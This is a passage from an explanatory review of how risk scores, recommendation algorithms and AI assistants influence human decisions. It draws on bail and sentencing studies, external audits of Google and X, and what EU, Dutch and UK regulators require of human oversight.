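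In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, signature bonds not followed by a new crime made up 52.4% of all cases with the score hidden and 53.1% with it shown. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although nobody can identify which people received it. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of all cases. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a method that adjusts for the details of each case, and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

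The recommendation influenced the judge's decisions but did not detectably improve or worsen their accuracy. The shift towards harsher decisions when the tool recommended cash bail may be a concern, because always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the data to work out when a court should show the score. The best rule they found was to show it only when someone had fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, plus a warning for violence. This would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score. Still, the analysis illustrates how an auditor could use a trial to design a control as well as to decide whether a tool passes.

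The score may have affected men and women differently. The judge gave signature bonds to 79% of women when the score was hidden and 84% when it was shown. For men, the figures were 74% and 72%. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on this only suggestive, partly because just 400 of the 1,891 people were women. They found that showing the score had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

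These results come from interim data in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the final analysis. The judge could also have carried habits learned from the score into cases where he or she didn't see it. Imai and colleagues checked whether receiving the score in one case affected decisions in others, and report that the data supported their assumption that it did not.

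### Learning from records without a trial

Most courts will not withhold a score at random, so researchers look for comparisons in ordinary records. The simplest method is to compare decisions before and after a court introduces a tool, but crime, laws and judges can change in the same period. If some courts introduce the tool earlier than others, researchers can account for changes that affect all the courts by comparing the early ones with those that do not have it yet.

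Another method uses the cut-off between two risk labels. Suppose a tool labels defendants with 13 points "moderate risk" and those with 14 "high risk". The two groups are almost equally risky, so the points alone would give judges little reason to treat them differently. If judges detain 30% of people with 13 points and 45% of people with 14, most of the jump probably comes from the label. This separates the label's influence from that of the information behind it, provided that nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody adjusts the points to get a particular label. Ben-Michael and colleagues list Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky among studies that use either cut-offs or the gradual introduction of a tool.

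Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on it by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. A legislature that knew how the tool performed but not how judges used it would have expected a much larger effect than it got.

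The overrides in Virginia helped some defendants and hurt others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such tools, explains that following the tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, and that judges reduced this harm by departing from it. But judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same risk score, so the right to override may have exposed Black defendants to the judges' own prejudice.

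Records alone can't prove prejudice, because defendants with the same score may differ in facts that the judge sees but the score leaves out. An auditor can still use the records to decide where to look. If the difference in sentences remains after the auditor compares cases with the same charges and circumstances, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

The 2026 review also describes a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of which overrides improve decisions. The study relied on courts' random assignment of cases, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to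 predict misconduct.

Both groups of judges used information that the algorithm lacked, but only one group used it well. These patterns are tentative because there were few judges, but they show why an auditor shouldn't set a target for the override rate. A rule that raised every judge's rate to 20% would probably add both good and bad overrides, and might make the second group's decisions even worse.

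### Why courts and laboratories seem to disagree

After reviewing studies from several fields, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. These findings seem to conflict with experiments in which wrong advice misled students, radiologists and other participants on a large scale.

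The review's conclusion is reasonable but needs some qualification. It describes the Wisconsin trial as a null result, which is correct for errors but not for decisions. It also says judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2024, judges agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when they did not see it and 75.5% of the time when they did. The review's mistake hides this difference, which the trial was able to measure.

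Some observational estimates are also larger than "at most modest". The review describes an analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63). If a court had been locking up 40% of people, this would reduce the share to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

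Dyevre and Shahvaroughi used targeted rather than exhaustive searches and acknowledge that they may have missed some studies. Nearly all the research comes from the United States. Most of the tools use old statistical formulas, and the review found only one example of advanced machine learning in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The results can't show how judges would respond to a modern language model that explains its recommendation and answers their questions.

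The results of laboratory experiments also vary, and can be modest when an experiment resembles the work of a court. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a program's prediction and could then revise their own. They changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. The experiment resembled a court's work in that participants had already committed to an answer and knew that the program was right only 68% of the time.

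The experiments that found large effects usually gave people wrong advice in cases where they would otherwise have done well. This is a good test of whether people can be misled, but it makes the advice unusually harmful. In Wisconsin, the recommendation and the judge's decision agreed most of the time anyway, and when they differed, it was often unclear which was right. An influence on a few disputed cases has little effect on the average across all cases.

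Judges also have more information and experience than most experimental participants. A volunteer with only a short profile and a score has to rely on one or the other, while a judge has the police account and the lawyers' arguments, and may have made thousands of similar decisions. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, cites a study in which advice that contradicted people's existing opinions influenced them less, but still influenced them. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

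The stakes are higher in court, and judges are accountable for the results. A judge who releases someone against a high score may fear bad publicity if that person commits a crime. Jailing someone against a low score carries less of this risk, because nobody will ever know whether it was necessary. Judges might therefore accept a tool's harsh recommendations more readily than its lenient ones. The table from the Wisconsin trial shows a larger shift when the tool recommended cash bail (8 points) than when it recommended a signature bond (3 points). This is consistent with judges following the tool selectively, but the judge had also disagreed with the tool more often in the cash bail cases, so there was more disagreement to reduce.

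Finally, an average effect can hide shifts in opposite directions, as happened on a small scale in Wisconsin. An auditor comparing a field study with an experiment should first check whether both report the same outcome, because experiments often report how many people followed wrong advice, while court studies often report how many people went to jail or reoffended.

The low override rates in Spain don't show how much VioGén's scores influence officers either, because they lack the baseline that the Wisconsin trial provided. The influence is small if officers would agree with the scores 94% of the time without seeing them, but very large if they would agree only 60% of the time.

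### Changes that a single audit would miss

A system's influence can change over the years. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool's effect on judges decreased with time, so an audit in the first year would have overstated its later influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline as reassurance that judges were not developing automation bias. They call for more studies that follow judges over time, since one tool in one state can't establish a general trend.

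Influence could also grow if people lose the ability to judge without the software. Gillen ran only one round of tests on airline pilots, so the study couldn't establish such a decline.

Loss of skill is easy to miss because it can make software look more useful. Suppose a hospital introduces a program that helps doctors find tumours in scans. In the first year, doctors find 90% of tumours with the program and 80% without it. Three years later, they still find 90% with it but only 70% without it. An auditor who compares the two ways of working would report that the benefit has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points, even though patients are no better off than in the first year. Patients will be worse off whenever the program fails or the hospital has to switch it off.

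To detect this, the auditor needs a measurement of the doctors' unaided skill from before the program arrived, and a similar one every year afterwards. Ordinary records can't provide the later measurements once the doctors use the program on every patient. The hospital could have the doctors read old scans without the program, so that no patient depends on the result. The scans must be new to the doctors each time but equally difficult, or a change in the test will look like a change in skill.

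The auditor also needs a comparison with similar doctors who don't use the program, because skills may decline for other reasons, such as heavier workloads or the departure of experienced staff. If unaided performance falls by 10 points in hospitals with the program and by 8 points in hospitals without it, most of the decline probably has another cause.

The software also changes. The Catalan government, for example, planned to update RisCanvi's algorithm in 2025. Officials may agree with a new version more or less often than with the old one, so an override rate measured before an update doesn't show how they respond to the new version. The records should therefore identify which version produced each rating.

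## Tests of deployed platforms from outside

Google, TikTok and X hold detailed records of how people respond to their algorithms, but outside researchers usually can't see them. Some laws give researchers a right to certain platform data. Without that right, researchers can still copy public pages, set up test accounts, ask users to share what they saw, or change what consenting users see. The last two methods reveal the most about people, but they also place the greatest burden on them.

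### Scraping and test accounts

Scraping means using a program to visit web pages and copy their contents. For example, an auditor could copy an online shop's search results for 500 products every day for a month and check whether the shop ranks its own brands above cheaper equivalents. The scraper collects only what the shop shows an unknown visitor, so the auditor learns nothing about personalised pages or how shoppers respond.

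Auditors can reach personalised pages with the automated test accounts, or sock puppets, described earlier. They make the accounts identical except for one thing, such as their stated age or the videos they watch, and compare what the platform shows each account. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) notes that auditors have traditionally left real users out of their tests to keep this control. Recruiting real users also takes a lot of time and money.

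Suppose an auditor creates 20 accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds. Ten of them watch every dieting video to the end, and the other ten skip them all. After a week, dieting videos make up 40% of the first group's feeds and 5% of the second group's. This is good evidence that the platform shows more dieting videos to accounts that watch them. But the test can't show that the videos changed what anyone ate, because the accounts only did what they were programmed to do. Even the 40% may be unrealistic, since a real teenager might get bored and start skipping the videos.

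Auditors can also pose as advertisers. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias, Hounsel and Feamster had volunteers post 477 computer-generated advertisements during the 2018 US election to see how Facebook and Google enforced their rules on political advertising, and found systematic errors. But an advertiser sees only what the platform reports. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) notes that LinkedIn's reports did not break down an advertisement's audience by gender or age, which makes it hard to tell whether mostly men saw a job offer. Ordinary advertisers may not know who saw their advertisements either. According to *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, a platform's delivery system can show an advertisement to a very different audience from the one the advertiser intended.

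### Data donated by users

In data donation, real users share what a platform has shown them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to run a program that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each of X's two feed settings. One setting shows posts selected by an algorithm, and the other shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In the first round, 784 people ran the program, and 599 did so in a second round seven weeks later.

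Each person supplied both a chronological and an algorithmic feed, so differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. The share of liberal posts rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, and the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

These figures describe real people's exposure, which test accounts can only imitate, but they don't measure influence. A user with many conservative posts in their feed may have been conservative already and followed accounts that share their views. Researchers have to alter the feed to find out whether it changed anyone's views.

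Browser extensions let researchers test a platform without its help. These small programs, which people add to their web browsers, can alter a page before it appears. In an early study described in *Out of Site* (2019), an extension silently removed links to Wikipedia from Google's results, and the quality of the results often dropped substantially. Researchers can run an experiment during people's ordinary browsing by having an extension make such changes at random.

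### Performative power

Researchers can use these experiments to estimate a platform's performative power, which is how far it can shift its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. The definition comes from *Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner. For clicks on one search result, it amounts to:

$$P = \max_{b \in B} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl| y_i(b) - y_i(\text{now}) \bigr|$$

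Here $n$ is the number of searches, "now" is the current arrangement of results, and $B$ is a list of alternatives. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the person making search $i$ clicks on the result and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. For each alternative $b$, the formula averages the size of the change in $y$ over all searches. Performative power is the largest of these averages.

Suppose 100 people search for running shoes, and the search engine moves one shop's link down the page. Thirty people who would have clicked on it no longer do, and 11 who would have ignored it now click. The move changed what 41 people did, so the performative power is at least 0.41. But nobody can observe the same search under both arrangements, so an experiment would show only a net loss of 19 clicks per 100 searches. Such an experiment therefore gives a lower bound on performative power, which here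 is 0.19.

The result also depends on which alternatives the auditor includes. A search engine could take away all of a shop's clicks by deleting its link, so if the auditor counted deletion as an alternative, the measure would mostly reflect how popular the link was. The auditor has to choose changes the platform might plausibly make. A high figure shows that the platform could influence many people if it tried, not that it has abused its power.

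*Performative Power* applies the definition to earlier research on search advertisements. Showing an advertisement in the top slot instead of the second added about one click for every 200 times it appeared, an increase of 21%.

### Rearranging Google's results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. One disputed question was how many clicks this diverted. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

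In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested similar changes on real searches. For five months from September 2023, 85 people used a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time someone searched, the extension briefly hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed it. It left some pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the top three results, hid the advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both.

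The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625, almost all of them on Google. They excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. The table shows what share of its clicks the first result lost after each change. The last four rows cover only searches that normally produce a shopping box.

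| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | About 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Box and advertisements added | 44% |
| Down one place, with box added | 53% |
| Down one place, with box and advertisements added | 66% |

Whichever result was at the top received the most clicks on average. Relevance mattered too, since Google's own first choice did better at the top than the results the extension promoted there.

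The figures for shopping boxes are less certain than those for position. Only 3.2% of the clicks, about 1,500, came from searches with a box, and these were divided among the arrangements. The extension also never added anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding a box by comparing pages that showed Google's box with pages where the extension had hidden it.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how such losses could affect a rival business. They suppose that 80% of visits to its website come from Google, and that 70% of those come when its link is one of the top two results. If demotion and added boxes removed about 53% of the clicks in those positions, Google could reduce the site's visits by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%. Only the 53% draws on the experiment, and it assumes a somewhat smaller loss in second place than in first. The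 other two percentages are hypothetical, so a regulator would need the site's own traffic figures.

Randomising each search gave the researchers many comparisons from only 85 people, but this assumes that changing one search doesn't affect how someone behaves in the next. People who noticed that Google's results had become worse might start reading further down the page. The researchers therefore kept the changes small, and early users gave no sign of noticing them. In the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users.

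### Swapping advertisements

Auditors can measure clicks immediately, but they have to follow users for longer to learn how attitudes change. Lam and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, in which 244 volunteers saw their own targeted advertisements for a week and then a partner's. They call it a sociotechnical audit because it examines the users as well as the algorithm.

Swapping advertisements between partners is a clever control, because each advertisement reaches both the person it was meant for and someone it was not. If people respond better to their own advertisements, the reason can't be that those were better made. The finding that people warmed to their partner's advertisements after a week is harder to interpret. Repetition is a likely cause, but people might also become more tolerant of any advertisements as a study goes on. Leaving some pairs unswapped in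 the second week would help to separate these explanations.

### Political attitudes on X

Two experiments have used similar methods to test how X's feed affects political attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts in the algorithmic feed during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. Affective polarization, the term used in both titles, means hostility towards the other party.

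A language model scored each political post by how many of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes it expressed, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days with a normal feed, participants entered one of two week-long experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The other participants in each experiment kept their normal feed for comparison.

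Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group (plausible range about 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler (about 0.2 to 4.8). The researchers equate each change to about three years of change in American attitudes, though both estimates are imprecise. They measured warmth the day after the experiment, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

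About three-quarters of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X. An auditor who relied on their answers would have concluded that the new order of posts had no influence.

Because the researchers had designed the new order themselves, the experiment measured what X could do to its users' attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues instead tested the algorithm that X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need an extension to change them. They paid people to stay on the assigned setting.

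About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who had to switch to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The table shows three of the results.

| View at the end of the experiment | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
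| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Average share of chosen priorities that were typically Republican | 37.8% | 42.5% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Neither party allegiance nor hostility towards the other party changed significantly. This is consistent with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, because moving hostile posts up or down can affect hostility even if X's choice of posts in 2023 did not.

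Among people already using the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one ended up with much the same views as those who stayed. This comparison included 3,759 people and the other only 1,206, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain the result. With permission, they collected the public lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers had identified, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who stop using the algorithm keep following the accounts it led them to, so it continues to influence their chronological feed.

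An auditor who tests a system only by removing it from experienced users could miss the influence it has already had. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta, found no detectable change in political attitudes when they switched the algorithm off. The same problem arises in auditing software that welfare officers have used for years.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The researchers assigned the new feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more sensitive to the algorithm, or less used to it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but people may differ in ways that nobody recorded,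 such as how much they want to control what they see.

### Who volunteers

Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but the participants may still differ from a platform's typical users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, approaching them personally or by email. Of the 5,626 people who began screening for the re-ranking experiment on X, 1,256 finished the study. Many dropped out because they used a phone or an unsupported browser, and the researchers excluded people who saw few political posts. Two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. Only 13% of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey for Gauthier and colleagues ran the program that saved their feeds.

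Even a well-run experiment can give a misleading estimate if its volunteers differ from other users. Suppose a search result loses 20 clicks per 100 searches by hurried users when it is moved down, but only 5 per 100 by careful ones. If 60% of volunteers are careful, the experiment will show an average loss of 11 clicks per 100 searches. If only 20% of all users are careful, the true loss is 17. The auditor could correct for this by giving hurried volunteers more weight, but only after finding out which volunteers are hurried. Adjusting for age and sex may not help if neither is closely related to how carefully people read.

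The bias can also lead a study to overestimate the effect on users as a whole. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among people who use it less.

### How a platform could interfere

None of these experiments needed the platform's permission, but all depended on features that a platform or advertiser could change. The table lists some ways this could happen.

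| Study | What it depended on | What could have obstructed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Labels in the code of Google's pages, and Google's shop for browser extensions | Google could have changed the labels or removed the extension from its shop |
| Lam and colleagues | An extension that could recognise and replace advertisements | Advertising companies could have made advertisements harder to distinguish from the rest of the page |
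| Piccardi and colleagues | An extension that intercepted the feed on X's website | X could have changed the feed's format or moved users to its phone app, where the extension doesn't work |
| Gauthier and colleagues | The choice between two feeds, and public lists of followed accounts | X could have removed the chronological feed, hidden the lists or changed its algorithm during the study |

A routine redesign could cause many of the same problems, even if no one meant to obstruct research. Changes to the algorithm are particularly hard to deal with because researchers may not know about them. A platform that could identify the participants might also treat them differently from other users.

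Independence from the platform has other drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues could directly check whether participants had kept to their assigned feed only for those who ran the extension, and relied on self-reports for the rest. With X's help, they could have seen every participant's setting and recruited a larger sample, but X would then have had some control over a study of its own influence.

### AI shopping and search assistants

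Auditors could adapt these methods to AI assistants that recommend products or choose which websites to cite. Because an assistant's answers vary, they could start by asking it the same question many times and recording which sellers or sources it names. If it names one shop in 60% of its answers and a rival with the same prices in 10%, auditors would have a reason to investigate but not proof of favouritism, because the first shop may have better reviews or a website that is easier for the software to read.

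The effect of payment on recommendations is harder to test from outside. Salvi and colleagues built the shopping assistant in their ebook experiment and decided which books to sponsor, but an outsider usually doesn't know who has paid a commercial assistant's owner. If the owner sells advertising, an auditor could become a customer, as Matias and colleagues did with political advertisements. For example, the auditor could list 40 similar products, pay to promote 20 chosen at random, and compare how often the assistant recommends each group.

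This would show whether payment changes the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations change what people buy. To test that, an extension could alter the assistant's answers before consenting shoppers see them. Swapping two search results is simple because each makes sense by itself. But an assistant's answer might recommend one kettle because it is quieter than another, so swapping their names would make the answer false. The assistant would also continue the conversation from its original answer, which the shopper never saw. It would be easier to hide a whole recommendation at random, or to add a "sponsored" label where the auditor knows someone has paid, and then record what shoppers buy.

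## Legal duties and what inspections have found

Outside researchers can study only what a platform leaves visible, but a law can require a system's owner, or an auditor the owner hires, to check the system. The table lists the main duties in Europe and New York City that apply to systems influencing decisions, with their status in October 2026.

| Law | Who has to check | What they check | Status |
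|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Nobody routinely, but authorities can investigate | Whether a system uses manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Whether a person can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
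| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor, every year | Whether the largest platforms meet their duties, including the duty to assess risks | In force |
| Data protection law in the EU and UK | The organisation that makes the decision | Whether a person is really involved | In force, with new UK wording since February 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, every year | How a hiring tool treats groups defined by sex and race | In effect since July 2023 |

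Several of these laws depend on how much a system influences people, but none expressly requires anyone to compare decisions made with and without the system.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. To show that a system breaks the ban on manipulation in Article 5, an authority has to establish four things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
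- It distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third element is influence in the causal sense, and an experiment can supply evidence for it. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was given one instruction to persuade them. But a case against that chatbot would probably fail on the fourth element, because a slightly less suitable ebook is not a significant harm. A case against the shopping assistant that praises a sponsored kettle would fail for the same reason. If a chatbot used the same method to persuade people to move their pensions into a bad fund, the harm would be much easier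 to show.

The ban covers systems that distort behaviour in effect as well as those that aim to, which reduces the need to prove intent. However, the word "purposefully" means some proof of intent is still needed. The ban also doesn't cover influence that involves no manipulative technique. For example, it doesn't apply when a judge follows a risk score out of habit, if the score isn't deceptive, even if the judge makes worse decisions as a result.

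Article 5 does not require companies to test their products for such effects. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap for the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the large chatbots. Developers who sign the code agree to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. They could use evidence like Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, because these measured changes in people's opinions and actions as well as manipulative tactics.

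### The duty that names automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits, and many systems used by police and courts. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and remain aware of automation bias.

The Act usefully names automation bias, but it only requires makers to enable users to be aware of it, and awareness may not change much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers who had read a warning about discriminatory software followed that software as readily as others followed the fair version. A maker could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual and adding an override button, without finding out whether users catch errors. This is why researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine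 wanted the Act to require tests of human oversight.

There have been no inspections under Article 14 yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

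### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, and places the strictest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks from the algorithms that recommend content, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay an independent firm each year to audit whether they have met their duties.

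The auditor checks how the company handles a risk. A platform can satisfy the auditor by writing a careful assessment of how its feed might affect elections and taking reasonable measures in response, even if neither the platform nor the auditor has measured whether the feed changes anyone's vote.

The Act's data access rules could do more to help researchers answer that question, because they let approved researchers request internal platform data to study these risks. For most participants, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on self-reports that they had kept to their assigned feed on X. In a similar European study, researchers could ask for the platform's own record of the setting, though they would still need to assign the feeds at random.

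### When a person's involvement counts

Data protection law treats fully automated decisions differently from decisions that people make with the help of software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations can make such decisions only in certain cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent.

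The restriction does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, so organisations have a reason to claim that one is. In 2023, the EU's highest court made that claim harder to rely on in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender's decision depends mainly on that score, even though a person at the lender makes the final decision.

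Under this ruling, whether the restriction applies can depend on how much a score influences the decision. If a lender's staff agreed with the software almost as often when they couldn't see its output, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did, the lender would have a good argument that its decisions didn't depend mainly on the score. Few lenders have tested this, so most would have to argue from their written procedures.

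The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to spell out what real human involvement requires. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives organisations questions about the software's design, the working process, the management and the people who review the software's output, but sets no pass mark. The Dutch government announced the finished guidelines that July in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

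According to the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer cannot consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If the reviewer could see only the clocking-in times, the review would have added nothing to the software's assessment.

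The authority also treats the way information appears on screen as a possible source of influence. A fraud score shown in red can lead a reviewer to suspect guilt before reading anything. If files are sorted alphabetically by city, someone from Amsterdam could be investigated more often than someone from Zoetermeer because their file comes first.

Reviewers who have the power to reject an algorithm's output may still be afraid to do so. The draft describes public employment offices in Poland where staff rarely overrode the algorithm's profiles of jobseekers. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer reportedly warned them not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

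The authority regards the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. It suggests several other checks:

- Reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm does, and the organisation compares the two.
- The organisation plants misleading data or outputs and sees whether reviewers notice.
- Reviewers regularly decide a case without the algorithm.
- The organisation adds randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected for investigation.

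The first check provides the baseline that the override rates in Catalonia and Spain lacked. The last check keeps reviewers from assuming that everyone on their list is suspicious. If an office mixes 20 random files into 100 selected ones, it can also estimate how much fraud there is among people the algorithm does not select.

This tool comes closer to a test of influence than anything else in the official guidance discussed here, but its use is voluntary and the draft does not require organisations to publish the results. The authority also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm, as seems to have happened in Poland.

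Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that public bodies may use algorithms to select people for checks without a specific law, provided that a person then meaningfully assesses each case. These bodies must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. Human review alone isn't enough, because even a perfect reviewer sees only the people the algorithm has picked. If it picks twice as many immigrants as it should, careful review may clear the innocent ones, but only after an investigation that other people never faced.

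In August 2025, more than four years after the benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was still pressing the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools. In a letter to the responsible minister, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it asked for the tools to be tested against Article 22, among other rules.

### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

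The UK kept the GDPR's basic distinction after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law changed the details. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This version of the rule took full effect on 5 February 2026. The UK also now lets organisations make solely automated decisions more freely, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations have to provide safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

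An employer who wrongly believes that a manager is making the decisions will not provide these safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Most thought they were using software to support decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely letting the software make them.

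According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, recruitment software typically gives each candidate a score for how well they suit the job. Employers said that managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the regulator's case study, software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same process can therefore include a human decision for a successful candidate and an automated one for an unsuccessful candidate.

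The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A manager who spent three minutes on each application would need 500 hours to read them all. Employers buy the software to avoid that work, but they may legally do so only if they admit that the software is making the decisions.

Psychologists and managers may help to choose what the software looks for, but this doesn't count as human involvement in a decision, because they do it long before anyone applies and can't change the result for a particular candidate. Some filters don't count as decisions because they only enforce a fixed rule, such as rejecting people who answer "no" when asked whether they have the right to work in the UK.

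The regulator also found that employers gave candidates too little information about how the software affected them. Many employers had not properly assessed whether its results were fair, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Some had not completed the risk assessment that data protection law requires, and many of the assessments the regulator reviewed left out required content.

These findings can't show how common the problem is, because they come from more than 30 employers who volunteered. Employers with something to hide may have stayed away, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The regulator stresses that its work was not an audit or investigation. It did not name any employer or product, or look at what happened to candidates. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated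 rejections entirely.

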